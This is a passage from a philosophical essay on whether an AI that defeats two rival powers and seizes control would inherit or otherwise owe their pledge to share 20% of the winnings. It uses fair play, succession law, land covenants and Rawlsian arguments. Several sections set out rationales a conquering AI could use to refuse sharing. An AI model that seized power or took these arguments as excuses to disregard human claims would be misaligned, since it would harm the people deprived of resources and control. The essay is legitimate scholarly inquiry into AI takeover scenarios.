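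Peace is the most promising basis for a duty that depends on the pledge. In the model with only two powers, winning is worth 4 points of utility more than losing. The 20% pledge cuts this difference to about 0.6, so each power has much less to fear from coming second and less reason to bomb its rival's data centres. If such an attack would have destroyed the AI, the AI survived because of the pledge. A misaligned AI may not care about peace for its own sake, but it would need to survive and have resources to achieve almost any goal, so peace is plausibly indispensable to it in Klosko's sense. On Simmons's account, the AI would also have to know that the pledge was keeping the peace and be willing to share in return for that peace.

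The original pledge would still fail Klosko's fairness requirement, because it offers the AI nothing in return. The revised pledge is fairer, since a losing AI receives the same 1,000 units as a losing power. But it is unclear whether this makes the AI a member of the scheme or only an outsider who was promised a benefit.

Hart's principle protects people who accepted restrictions when the rules required it, so the claim against the AI also depends on what the signatories gave up. If an AI wins, neither power has ever had to hand over its 20%, and the AI can object that neither has given up anything. The powers could answer that they were ready to hand it over, much as soldiers who stand guard contribute to a country's defence even if no enemy comes. That answer has some force, particularly if they also passed up chances to attack each other. The fair-play claim is therefore serious if the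 pledge prevented a war, though that would be very hard to establish.

### Debts to one's makers

People sometimes argue that an AI would owe its makers for creating it. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito urges him to escape. Socrates imagines the Laws of Athens objecting that they governed his parents' marriage and required his father to educate him. The Laws conclude that he is their child and servant and must not try to destroy them. A developer could make a similar argument to an AI it had built and trained.

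Besides his upbringing, the Laws argue that Socrates agreed to obey them by staying in Athens as an adult, when he could have taken his property and left. An AI that its developer never allowed to leave has made no comparable choice. Without such an agreement, the claim that creating someone earns their obedience is hard to accept. Few people think, for example, that parents may take a fifth of their grown children's wealth in return for raising them.

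A creator may owe something to what it creates. In his dissent in *Lawrence v Fox*, Comstock discussed *Dutton v Poole*, an old English case in which a father planned to sell timber to provide for his daughter. His heir promised to pay her £1,000 if the father left the trees standing. The judges let the daughter and her husband enforce the promise, partly because a father owes "a kind of debt to the child to be provided for". If developers resemble parents in this respect, their duties to their AIs may come before any duties the AIs have to them.

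Even so, gratitude may be appropriate if a developer made sacrifices to treat its AI well. But the AI would have the same reason for gratitude without the pledge. Gratitude also doesn't settle what the AI should do. Klosko, in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, finds that theories based on gratitude have difficulty explaining exactly what citizens owe the state, and they would have at least as much difficulty explaining why an AI owes 20% and not 2%. An AI might also owe its gratitude to the engineers who trained it, who may not be the people the pledge was meant to pay.

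### Would a duty of fair play amount to 20%?

The signatories accepted a rule that the winner hands over 20%. Hart's phrase "a similar submission" suggests that an AI that benefited from this rule and then won would have to follow it too. Some recent critics of fair play, among them Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown, reply that people who benefit from a scheme may choose how to reciprocate. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, discusses their example of a runner who uses paths that his neighbours clean every Saturday. The runner refuses to help clean but bakes them cakes every week. This seems fair, provided that the baking is roughly proportionate to the neighbours' work.

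Klosko accepts that people who benefit often have this freedom. In another of his examples, neighbours trim the trees on Clara's street and then demand that she paint the firehouse red. The demand may be unfair even if the trimming benefits her more than the painting would burden her, because the neighbours chose both tasks without consulting her. The two powers would treat the AI the same way if they settled on 20% without consulting it.

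Klosko thinks people normally have to follow a scheme's own rules when it provides an indispensable good such as national defence. He imagines Alicia, who would rather make films about the army than serve in it. If everyone could choose their own contribution, people would tend to overrate theirs, and the defence might collapse. People also disagree about what a fair contribution is, and Klosko would settle such disagreements democratically, with a vote for each person.

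These arguments do not apply well to an AI that has already won. Defence is a continuing task, and Klosko allows more freedom where the work is already complete, as when trees need trimming only once in ten years. By the time the AI takes control, the contest between the two powers is over and the pledge is no longer needed to keep the peace. No scheme would collapse if the AI repaid the signatories in some other way. The AI also had no vote on the terms.

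Klosko's worry about bias still applies, since an AI that judged its own debt might well set it too low. But the signatories would have just as much reason to set it too high, so their figure has no special authority. A fair return should be proportionate to what they did for the AI. It might be more than 20% if they risked a great deal to keep the peace, and far less if they gave up almost nothing. The AI would owe exactly 20% only if the powers had offered it a benefit on condition that it share 20% if it won, and it had knowingly accepted when it could have refused.

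## Whether a successor inherits its predecessors' promises

In October 2010 Germany made the last payment arising from loans it had raised in 1924 and 1930 to help pay First World War reparations. Few of the taxpayers who funded it had been alive when the Weimar Republic borrowed the money, and Germany had since gone through dictatorship, occupation, division and reunification, but it still treated the debt as its own. Its duty to pay was an inherited obligation, one that passes to a successor from whoever first took it on. If an AI victor took a signatory's place in the same way, it might owe the 20% without having promised anything or accepted any benefit.

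### The case for inheritance

The philosopher Janna Thompson based a moral case for inherited obligations on what people want from those who outlive them. Most people care about things beyond their own lifetimes, such as their children's future, their life's work or their reputation. Thompson calls these "lifetime-transcending interests", and she thinks it is hard to live a meaningful life without any.

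*Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"*, a God and the Good Life teaching page with extracts from her work, includes one of her examples. Aunt Mabel, a fundamentalist Christian, wants a Christian burial with all her organs intact. Her only surviving relative is an atheist who would rather donate the organs and cremate the body. But the atheist wants her own survivors to respect her wish to be a donor, so she has reason to support a general practice of respecting such wishes. Under that practice, she should bury Aunt Mabel as Aunt Mabel asked.

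Thompson makes a similar argument about states. Governments sign treaties and borrow money on the understanding that later governments will honour what they agreed. Citizens who want to make such lasting commitments should therefore keep the ones they inherit. Thompson also thinks that communities which last for generations owe one another respect, which includes keeping their predecessors' agreements unless there is a good moral reason not to. She doesn't think every demand on successors is legitimate. For example, children can't be required to keep their parents' religion. Her test is whether people would accept the same demand from their own predecessors.

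On this view, a later American government would probably have to honour the sharing pledge. The argument is weaker for an AI victor, because it may never need successors to keep its promises. It could run indefinitely, or build replacements that were certain to carry out its wishes. An AI unsure what its replacements would want would be more like Thompson's citizens, since it would have to hope that they honoured its commitments. But that would only give it a reason to support a practice of honouring the commitments of earlier AIs. It would need a further reason to extend that practice to the humans who came before it.

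In 1790 Edmund Burke described society as a partnership among the dead, the living and the unborn, an idea that may explain how a successor could inherit its predecessors' promises. Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, defends a version of this idea, although he accepts that it is a strange sort of contract. The partners never agreed to it, and nobody can enforce it impartially, because any enforcer would belong to the living generation. Dees compares it to a marriage, in which the partners value the relationship itself and can make long-term plans because they expect it to last. He also requires reciprocity, so no generation should impose a duty on another that it would refuse to carry out itself.

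Dees thinks that living in the same place is not enough to make people partners. In his view, today's Americans belong to a different society from the native peoples of 1450, and the modern French to a different society from the ancient Gauls. An AI that displaced human society would be in much the same position as the settlers who displaced those native peoples, so occupying the same ground would not make it humanity's partner. The answer would be less clear if AIs had lived and worked among humans for decades before one of them took control, since Dees treats membership as a matter of degree.

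### Locke, Jefferson and the freedom of the living

In section 116 of his *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke wrote that a man must keep his own promises but cannot "by any compact whatsoever" bind his children or posterity. He reasoned that a grown son is as free as his father was, so the father has no more right to give away the son's liberty than anyone else's. He did allow that a father could attach conditions to his land, which the son would have to accept if he wanted to own it.

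Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something without damaging it for whoever comes next. Using mortality tables, Jefferson estimated that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and he concluded that no nation could rightfully take on a debt that would last longer. In an 1813 letter that Dees quotes, he wrote that one generation has no more right to bind the next than to bind the inhabitants of another country. This argument would apply even more strongly to an AI victor, which would be more foreign to the people who made the promises than their own descendants are.

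Madison replied that some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, also benefit later generations, and that people who enjoy the improvements made by the dead should bear part of the expense. According to Intergenerational Justice Review's *Historical Injustice* (2009), the philosopher Pranay Sanklecha similarly argues, against David Miller, that people inherit responsibility for their nation's past wrongs only if they have benefited from them. If a successor's responsibility depends on benefit, inheritance adds little to the argument from benefits. An AI victor would owe something for what it had received, and it wouldn't matter much whether it was anybody's successor.

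Gosseries (2007), in *Should They Honor The Promises of Their Parents' Leaders?*, asks whether poor countries must repay foreign debts that earlier governments ran up. He thinks the answer should depend on distributive justice, the fair division of benefits and burdens, because this treats each generation as separate from its parents. He favours a narrow version, in which only the loan's effects on the two communities' descendants count. In a broad version, how well off they were in general would also count, and lenders might then stop lending to the poor. Gosseries compares this to making employers pay disadvantaged workers more, which would discourage them from hiring those workers.

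Neither version would give an AI victor an inherited duty to hand over 20%. On the narrow version, the AI owes nothing for the original pledge itself, which transferred nothing to it, though it might owe something for any peace the pledge secured. The broad version might require an enormous transfer, because the AI would have nearly everything and humans almost nothing, but it would require the same transfer if nobody had signed a pledge.

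Gosseries points out that people usually don't choose their country, whereas shareholders choose to invest in a company. An AI that seizes power also chooses its position, and could have avoided the burdens that came with it. In this respect it has less cause to complain than a human heir, and it is fairer to hold it to those burdens, though the *Thomson* case showed that a party can take something over without agreeing to its terms.

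### Why a revolution does not cancel a state's debts

International lawyers distinguish a new government from a new state. Oosterlinck, Panizza and colleagues explain in *Odious Debts* that under customary international law, a state's debts continue even when its government or form of government changes. This is the rule behind the Tinoco arbitration, which the United Nations published as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

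In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the armed forces to overthrow the president. He held an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259, and introduced a new constitution. His government lasted until 1919. The restored government passed a law cancelling the Tinoco government's contracts, and Britain objected on behalf of two companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in banknotes that Costa Rica refused to honour, and an oil company had lost its concession to explore and drill across half the country.

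The sole arbitrator was William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States. Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's rule had violated its constitution and that Britain had never recognised his government. Taft thought neither point settled the matter, because a revolution that complied with the constitution it overthrew would be "a contradiction in terms", and refusing to recognise a government didn't stop it from governing. Tinoco had controlled the whole country for two years with no rival government, while the courts and the legislature kept working. His government could therefore take on obligations for Costa Rica that continued after it fell.

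Taft also quoted a legal treatise according to which a government that has completely replaced the regular authorities inherits their debts and passes on its own. Under this rule, an AI that overthrew the American government and ruled in its place would have to make the United States pay what earlier governments had promised.

Britain still lost on the main claims because of their particular facts. The bank had paid out $200,000 when Tinoco's fall was plainly near. Half went to Tinoco for the expenses of a trip abroad and half to his brother, supposedly to cover four years' salary and costs as minister to Italy. Taft held that the bank must have known the brothers would use the money for themselves, so Costa Rica did not have to repay it. The bank got only Costa Rica's right to a $100,000 mortgage on the brother's estate. The oil concession failed because it limited the company's future taxes.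 Under Tinoco's own constitution, only the full Congress could grant such a limit, and only one chamber had approved it.

A successor therefore inherits a promise only if the promise was valid to begin with. If an American president signed the sharing pledge without whatever approval the Constitution required, an AI government could object to it as Taft objected to the oil concession. The bank's claim also shows that a state's debts are separate from those of the people who run it. An AI that governed the United States would have to pay China from American resources, but it wouldn't automatically owe a share of anything it owned in its own right. An AI victor might have built most of its wealth outside any state, in which case China's fifth could be worth very little.

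### Governments that refused to pay

Early in 1918 the Bolsheviks annulled the debts of earlier Russian governments, including all foreign loans. Soviet diplomats later argued that a government born of revolution was not bound by the obligations of the one it had overthrown. Taft's 1923 ruling reached the opposite conclusion. The Soviet Union settled old claims with Britain in 1986, and in 1996 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million. A powerful government can ignore an inherited debt for decades, but the settlements suggest that other states never accepted that the debt had disappeared.

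Some refusals rest on a narrower argument about "odious debt". As Oosterlinck and colleagues describe it, a state may refuse to repay a loan if a despot borrowed the money, the population got no benefit, and the lender had reason to know this. They trace calls for such a doctrine to at least 1898, when the United States repudiated debts that Cuba had incurred under Spanish rule. They know of no tribunal that has explicitly recognised the doctrine. Howse (2007) gives the idea more legal support, arguing that international law has never treated the duty to repay as absolute. *Some Promises Ought Not Be Honored* extends the moral argument from despots to any government that borrows in its people's name and uses the money for private or illegitimate purposes.

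An AI victor could try the same odious-debt argument. It could say that humans with no mandate from any AI promised one another a share of what an AI would later produce, that the AI got nothing in return, and that everyone who stood to gain knew this. The argument would have real force if humans had kept the AI in something like forced labour and pledged its earnings to one another. It is much weaker if the AI seized the resources from the people who now ask for a share, because the argument is meant to protect a population after its oppressor has gone, and here the AI would be the one in power.

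The AI might also compare itself to a former colony. Under the "clean slate" rule in Article 16 of the 1978 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties, a newly independent state does not have to keep a treaty merely because it applied to the territory before independence. Colonial powers had signed those treaties without the consent of the people they ruled, much as a developer might sign a pledge without consulting its AI. But under Article 34, when part of a state breaks away in other circumstances, existing treaties generally stay in force.

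The comparison with a colony works best for an AI that escapes its developer and wants only to run its own affairs. A colony that wins independence is not bound by its former rulers' promises within its own territory, but it gains no claim to their territory. A victorious AI has taken nearly everyone else's resources, so it cannot use its own right to independence to justify refusing to share them.

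### Obligations that attach to land

Locke thought that a father could attach conditions to his land even though he could not bind his son directly. English law reached a similar result in *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), decided by the High Court of Chancery. In 1808 Tulk sold the garden in the middle of London's Leicester Square and kept several of the houses around it. The buyer, Elms, promised for himself and later owners to maintain the garden and keep it free of buildings. Moxhay, who eventually bought the garden, had made no such promise but knew about Elms's. He wanted to build there, and Tulk asked the court to stop him.

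The Lord Chancellor ruled for Tulk. He thought the restriction would have lowered the price of the garden, so it would be unfair if Elms could buy it cheaply and sell it the next day for more to someone who was free to ignore Elms's promise. Nobody could safely sell part of their land if later owners could make the rest worthless. Moxhay had to respect the restriction because he had known of it, even though he had never agreed to it.

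An AI that took the garden by force would have paid nothing for it, so the first of these reasons would not apply. But English courts have not limited the rule to buyers. *Re Nisbet and Potts' Contract*, decided in the early twentieth century, held that a squatter who gained ownership by occupying land for long enough had to respect a covenant on it. The squatter had neither bought the land nor dealt with any of its previous owners. An AI victor could therefore be in a similar position to Moxhay even though it seized what it owns.

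Later courts narrowed the rule in a way that matters for the pledge. A duty to refrain from doing something can bind later owners, but a duty to act or pay generally cannot. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Rhone v Stephens*, the case about the neglected roof. The Independent reported in *Equity will not enforce positive covenant against successor* (1994) that the courts would not make owners spend money or act under a promise they had not made. Lord Templeman explained that a restriction takes away part of what a person owns, so later owners never acquire that part. A duty to spend money is a matter of contract, which binds only the parties.

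Lawyers often avoid this problem by using leases. Estates Gazette explains that a tenant's duties, whether to act or to refrain from acting, pass to whoever takes over the lease. Humans could in principle lease data centres to an AI on condition that it share what it produces. But the duty lasts only as long as the lease, and an AI that had taken control would be unlikely to regard itself as a tenant.

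Treaties can also attach duties to territory. Under Article 12 of the 1978 convention, if a treaty restricts the use of territory for the benefit of foreign territory, a group of states or all states, the restriction still applies when another state takes over the territory. In 1856 Russia promised Britain and France not to fortify the Åland Islands in the Baltic. Finland later became independent and claimed the islands. In 1920 a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that any state in possession of them had to respect the ban.

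International law passes duties to act on to successors more readily than English land law does. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Slovakia had inherited a treaty under which Czechoslovakia and Hungary had agreed to build and operate dams on the Danube. But that treaty concerned a particular stretch of river that the two states controlled when they signed it, whereas a promise of a fifth of everything is not attached to any particular place.

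### Giving 20% and leaving 20%

These rules suggest that the wording of the pledge could matter a great deal. If land law is the right comparison, a pledge to "give 20%" will normally bind the signatories but not an AI that takes their property, because it requires the winner to hand something over. A pledge that says "do not take the last 20%" can bind later owners, since it requires the winner to leave something alone.

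Changing the wording isn't enough, because English courts look at what a covenant requires. A promise "not to let the roof fall into disrepair" is really a promise to repair it. Similarly, if the winner had already taken everything, "do not keep more than 80%" would still require it to hand over the other 20%. The signatories would have to identify the reserved resources in advance, so that an AI could comply by leaving them untouched.

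They would also need to own the resources they restricted and something the restriction protected. Tulk could enforce the covenant because he had kept houses on the square. Nobody owns distant galaxies, so two countries could more plausibly restrict the use of their own land and water for the benefit of people living nearby than reserve a fifth of those galaxies. That pledge would be much smaller, but it might protect what the losers needed most.

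Even if an AI leaves resources for people, they may not be able to use them. In the earlier model, an AI that takes 8,000 units and leaves 2,000 gives each power 1,000, provided that the powers can reach and divide the reserve. If they can use only a tenth of it, each gets 100. If human winners still hand over a full 20%, each power's average utility is ¼ × 3.903 + ¼ × 3.301 + ½ × 2 = 2.801, which is equivalent to receiving 632 units for certain. That is well below the 2,000 units that full sharing would be worth, but ten times the 63 units that each power's prospects would be worth if the AI left nothing.

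The signatories could therefore put both duties in one pledge. Each would promise to give the other 20% if it won, and they would separately set aside a reserve that no later owner may take. The promise to give would bind the signatories themselves, and the reserve would be their best chance of creating a duty that an AI could inherit.

### Four descriptions of an AI victor

Whether an AI victor inherits anything depends on how it came to power and what it took over.

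| Description | Facts that would make it apt | What the AI would inherit |
|---|---|---|
| New government of a continuing state | It rules through the state's institutions, the population broadly accepts it, and no rival government remains | Responsibility for making the state keep its promise |
| Successor to a company | It merges with a developer that signed, or carries on the same business in a new form | The developer's promise |
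| Owner of encumbered property | It takes property that the signatories had validly restricted, and it knows of the restriction | A duty to respect the restriction |
| Outside conqueror | It defeats the signatories and rules in its own name | Nothing under the pledge |

The first description has some odd results. The United States promised 20% to China, not to its own citizens. If an AI took over the American government and the United States then won, China would have a claim but Americans would not. If the AI then merged the two countries, the same state would both owe the money and be entitled to it. A debt normally ends when debtor and creditor become the same party, so an AI that ruled the world as one state might owe nothing under the pledge.

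The order of events matters too, because each power promised to share only if it won. An AI that took over Washington and then won the contest would inherit the promise and meet its condition. If the AI defeated both countries before taking over their governments, neither country would have won, so the AI would inherit no duty to share.

In company law, whether a successor inherits debts also depends on how the takeover happened. When two American companies merge, the surviving company takes on the debts of both. A company that only buys another's assets normally doesn't take on its debts. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take on the debts, if the sale was really a merger, if the buyer is just the old company under a new name, or if the sale was meant to cheat creditors.

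The last exception could apply if an AI moved its developer's money and computers into a new company and left the old one bankrupt. The people the developer had promised to pay might then pursue the assets, since the new company had given nothing for them. The AI itself might be the most valuable of those assets. But a firm that signed something like the Windfall Clause would owe a share of enormous profits only after making them. If the AI left before then, no payment would be due for the new company to inherit.

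All these rules developed in societies with courts, and an AI victor might leave no courts. Hart's swindler still owed his rent, but other people kept the legal system going. If nobody keeps it going, the legal duty probably ends with the system. The moral reasons for the law may still apply, and these differ between the four descriptions.

States honour their predecessors' debts partly because they will need to borrow again, but an AI victor would not need to. Fairness to those who have already done their part is a more durable reason. If China had given up its own AI programme in return for the American promise, its sacrifice would be real even if no court still existed to recognise it. The rule against cheating creditors and the Lord Chancellor's concern for the neighbour whose remaining land might become worthless protect people in a similar way. These reasons also depend on the pledge,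 because without it China would have made no sacrifice in reliance on it and the neighbours would have no restriction to count on.

Jefferson would have doubted that such reasons are enough. In his letter to Madison, he argued that a dead man's creditors can claim his land only because their society has a rule that lets them. If the society has no rules about who gets the land, the land goes to whoever occupies it first. After a takeover, there might be no rules that both humans and the AI recognised, and the AI would get the land as its first occupant. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to show that reliance on a promise can create claims against a successor without shared rules, which is much harder than showing that it can under existing law.

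The pledge has the least legal support if the AI is an outside conqueror, which is the most natural description of an AI that takes control against everyone's will. In 1899, shortly before its war with Britain, the South African Republic seized gold from a mining company. Britain won the war and annexed the country, and the company asked the British Crown to pay for the gold. In *West Rand Central Gold Mining Company v The King* (1905), the court rejected the claim, holding that a conqueror may decide which of the defeated state's debts to take on.

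International law no longer lets states gain territory by force, and the 1978 convention applies only to lawful successions. A conquering AI would therefore gain no right to what it had taken, but it would not become a party to the losers' promises either. Its duty to return what it took could come to far more than the pledge's 20%, so an AI would not necessarily owe less by abolishing Congress than by keeping it sitting and perhaps inheriting the pledge.

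## Duties an AI might have without any agreement

An AI that conquers humanity and inherits none of its obligations may still have duties. Philosophers use the term "natural duty" for a moral duty that a person has whether or not they agreed to it. For example, someone who finds a child drowning in a pond ought to pull the child out, even if they never promised to. The pledge can't be the source of such a duty, but it might help settle what the duty requires.

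### What the AI would have agreed to

A defender of the pledge could say that the AI would have signed it if someone had asked before anyone knew who would win. The argument borrows from Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or position in it, so that they couldn't design the rules to favour themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes this "original position" as Rawls's account of the moral point of view on justice.

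The earlier model, in which an AI has an even chance of taking control, gives a rough idea of what the three parties would choose. The table assumes that all three have logarithmic utility and that whoever wins keeps to the terms. Its last column is for someone who doesn't yet know which of the three they will be.

| Terms | Worth to the AI | Worth to each power | Worth to someone who could be any of the three |
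|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 units | 10 units | about 22 units |
| Original 20% pledge, with nothing for a losing AI | about 89 | 2,000 | about 710 |
| Revised 20% pledge, split between both losers | about 2,828 | about 1,682 | 2,000 |
| Equal split | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |

An AI that knew it was the AI, but not whether it would win, would not have agreed to the original pledge, because keeping it would reduce the value of the AI's prospects from 100 units to 89. It would have agreed to the revised pledge. Someone in Rawls's original position would also have agreed to the revised pledge, but would prefer an equal split. Rawls's method therefore supports sharing, but not the 20% figure. It also rules out two powers keeping the losers' share to themselves, since anyone in the original position might turn out to be a citizen of another country, such as Brazil.

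Even if the AI would have agreed, that probably doesn't bind it. In *The Original Position* (1973), Ronald Dworkin granted that people would choose Rawls's principles, but asked why that should matter to anyone who hadn't actually chosen them. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, "is no contract at all". If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable, no court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday. An AI that has already won is in the same position as the owner on Wednesday.

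The AI's reasons for agreeing would matter too. In another of Dworkin's cases, a player would have accepted a rule only because he badly wanted to join the game and someone else insisted on it. Once play has begun without the rule, the fact that he would have given in is no argument for applying it to him. Similarly, an AI might accept almost any terms while its developer could switch it off, and its acceptance would be evidence of the developer's power rather than of the terms' fairness.

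Dworkin thought a hypothetical agreement can point to a good argument. In his example, two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he will win. He would certainly have agreed to throw it in if asked before the deal, which suggests that this solution is so obviously fair that only someone with a winning hand would object. But the reason to accept it is its fairness. If he could show that the solution was unfair, his hypothetical agreement would add nothing.

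Hypothetical choices may also help to measure a fair share. Clayton (2015) points out in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* that Dworkin used such reasoning in his theory of justice. Dworkin estimated what society owes disabled people by asking how much insurance everyone would buy if they all faced the same risk of disability. In the same way, the table suggests that a loser's fair share is much more than nothing, and that a losing AI should get one too.

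None of this requires an actual pledge, because the AI's hypothetical choice would be the same if nobody had signed anything. A signed pledge is at most some evidence of what is fair. Two rival powers that don't know which of them will win have reason to choose terms the loser could tolerate, so the 20% they agreed on is a better guide to a fair division between them than a figure the winner picks afterwards. It is a poor guide to what they owe AIs or Brazilians, because both powers knew they would not be in either group's position.

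### A natural duty to support just arrangements

Rawls also thought that everyone has a natural duty to comply with just institutions that apply to them, and to help create new ones when this isn't too burdensome. In *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, Klosko finds Rawls's arguments for this duty sketchy and unsatisfactory. Waldron (1993) defends the duty more fully in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*.

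In 1985 French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour and killed an activist. Many people believe that French officials then urged the agents to lie in court, and France got other governments to press New Zealand for their release. Most people would call this obstruction a further wrong, even though the officials had never promised to respect New Zealand's courts and had probably gained nothing from them. Waldron concludes that everyone, everywhere, has a duty not to undermine just institutions.

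Waldron calls people insiders to an institution if it exists partly to settle their claims. Insiders have further duties to the institution. For example, a New Zealander must take no more than her share under New Zealand's tax and welfare system and must accept official rulings about what that share is, while a French citizen only has to avoid sabotaging the system.

The original pledge offers the AI nothing, so the AI is an outsider. It would have a duty not to sabotage the sharing between the two powers, for example by hacking the accounts through which the United States pays China. Seizing everything that both countries own would be worse, but that would be wrong even if there were no pledge. Under the revised pledge, the AI has a claim of its own, so it is an insider, and the rule that winners hand over 20% could apply to it directly.

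The pledge can help modestly here, because justice often permits several answers and people still need to settle on one. Driving on the left is as just as driving on the right, but a country has to choose, and visitors must follow its choice even though they had no say in it. Suppose justice requires an AI victor to leave humans a substantial share, but permits anything from 15% to 25%. The pledge could set the share at 20%, which would give the AI a reason to hand over exactly that amount.

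Waldron sets three conditions for a natural duty to support an institution. The institution must be just, it must be capable of doing its job, and there must be a good reason to support it over its rivals, a condition he calls legitimacy. Popular support can supply that reason, and it then affects the duties of outsiders as well as supporters. Human signatures could therefore affect an AI's duties even though it never signed. A pledge that most of humanity had joined would have a better claim to the AI's support than a private deal between two governments.

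The condition about capability is harder to meet after an AI has won. Waldron thinks nobody has a natural duty to support a lost cause, such as a government in exile, and a pledge whose signatories have all lost looks like one. But a cause is usually lost because too few other people will support it. An AI that controls most resources could make the pledge work by complying, so it couldn't use the pledge's failure as an excuse.

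Simmons, who rejects this kind of duty as a basis for political obligation, imagined that strangers in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, ran it fairly and demanded dues from him. He thought he would owe them nothing, because people can't force an institution on him, however just it is. Waldron replies that the institute may operate fairly, but justice doesn't require anyone to support philosophers. If the strangers were instead helping homeless people who weren't getting all they were entitled to, and nobody else was doing so, he thinks people might have to pay. Pomona College's teaching notes suggest an answer for Simmons, which is that states, like the institute, wrote the rules they now claim the right to administer.

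If Waldron is right, the AI's duty depends on whether people are entitled to what the pledge would give them. They have a strong claim to food, homes and the land they already live on, but a much weaker claim to a fifth of the galaxies an AI might reach. In asking for the galaxies, the signatories look more like the strangers in Montana.

People left out of an unfair arrangement may be free to resist it. Waldron considers a Bangladeshi who interferes with a richer country's institutions to bring about fair sharing between countries, and suggests that people in the richer country may have no right to complain. An AI or a Brazilian left out of the pledge could make a similar argument. But this excuses only interference that makes the fairer arrangement more likely. An AI couldn't use the pledge's unfairness to justify keeping everything for itself, and would have to share more widely than the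 pledge requires.

The duty may also weaken when others ignore it. *The natural duty of justice in non-ideal circumstances* argues that the more unjust a situation is because people haven't complied, the less this duty demands, and that most of what people owe then comes from the duty of beneficence. An AI could hardly claim a weaker duty if it had caused the injustice itself. If beneficence did become the main duty, though, the AI would owe people whatever they needed, and the 20% figure would no longer matter.

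### Plans that people built on the pledge

People might arrange their lives around the pledge. China might close its AI laboratories, and Brazil might never open any, because both expect a share from whoever wins. They can demand that the pledge be kept only by those who made it, but everyone has a general duty not to wreck other people's plans carelessly. Suppose villagers have built houses below a dam because its owner promised never to open the floodgates. Someone who captures the dam never made that promise, but still shouldn't open the floodgates, because people now live below them.

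This argument depends on the promise, since nobody would have built the houses without it. The promise changes the facts to which an ordinary duty applies, as the price rise does in Enoch's example, but it doesn't bind the new owner.

Waldron notes that, in law, an outsider who incites one party to break a contract can wrong the other party. An AI that persuaded the United States not to make a payment it owed China would fit this description. An AI that defeated both countries would not, because no payment would then be due. Spoiling other people's plans also isn't always wrong, since a new supermarket can put every grocer in town out of business without wronging any of them.

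The duty would presumably cover only reasonable reliance, and it is hard to see why relying on an AI that had agreed to nothing was reasonable. The villagers can reasonably expect any later owner not to drown them, since everyone has a duty not to drown people. China could reasonably expect 1,000 units from an AI victor only if there was already some reason to think that the AI would pay, or should. China's reliance can't be that reason, because the argument would then be circular.

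The AI might also owe much less than the pledge promised. Compensating someone for relying on a promise means putting them back where they would have been had they not relied on it. In the model, China would have kept its laboratories and its one-in-four chance of winning, which together were worth 10 units to it, while the pledge would have given it 1,000.

A duty based on reliance also covers people who never signed the agreement. If Brazil didn't sign but relied on the agreement and gave up as much as China did, its claim is as good as China's. Unfairness to AIs could weaken both claims. If the signatories had planned to live off the forced labour of AIs that could suffer, an AI would have no more duty to protect those plans than an escaped slave has to protect a plantation's profits.

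### Can an AI have duties?

A hurricane or a tiger that kills people hasn't failed in a duty. An AI that defeated humans might be no different in this respect, only more dangerous. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) report two standard conditions for holding an agent responsible for an action. One concerns what the agent should have known at the time. The other requires the agent to be responsive to reasons for and against the action, including moral reasons.

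An AI able to outwit every government would surely know that people need food, and what a promise is. Responding to moral reasons is harder. An AI might be able to describe them perfectly, as an atheist can explain the rules of a religious fast, yet be unable to act on them. If so, it may be closer to the hurricane than to Hart's swindler, who could have paid his rent and chose not to. Its indifference would make it dangerous but would also excuse it, whereas an AI that could respond to moral reasons but preferred not to would have no such excuse.

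Neither condition mentions consciousness, and philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent needs it. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a system can be a moral agent without being conscious if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without outside prompting, can change the rules it follows, and can cause moral good or harm. Kenneth Einar Himma replied in 2009 that moral agents must be able to choose freely and to understand right and wrong, and that both abilities require consciousness. Companies owe money and break promises without being conscious, which seems to count against Himma's view, but conscious people make their decisions, and an unconscious AI victor might have nobody in that role.

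O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law imposes duties on persons, and that AI systems are not legal persons. At present, an AI has no more legal duty to follow the law than a cow does. Even if Congress turned the pledge into a statute requiring the winner to share, an AI winner would have no legal duty to do so. The cases about Thomson, Lidl and Moxhay may show what is fair between two parties, but as law they don't apply to an AI.

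Courts could treat an AI as having broken the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe doubts that this test would work well for AIs that can copy themselves, erase their own memories or deal with hundreds of people at once, because no human could do these things. The test also couldn't cover laws written only for AIs. O'Keefe would prefer the law to impose duties on AI systems directly, which it could do without giving them any rights. Such a law could make a victorious AI share but give a losing AI nothing, which would be as unfair to AIs as the original pledge.

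### Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect others

An AI with a duty to share may still see no reason to share. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in his 1978 book *Reason and Morality* that an agent who ignores other people's basic interests contradicts itself. If he was right, even a misaligned AI would have to accept some moral duties, simply because it acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his argument, which would apply to an AI as follows.

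1. The AI acts voluntarily and for a purpose, so it must regard that purpose as good, at least in the thin sense of being worth achieving. A burglar regards burglary as good in this sense.
2. To achieve almost any purpose, it needs freedom and well-being, meaning control over its own behaviour and the general abilities and resources that successful action requires. It must therefore accept that "I must have freedom and well-being."
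3. It must then hold that others should not interfere with its freedom and well-being, which amounts to claiming a right to them.
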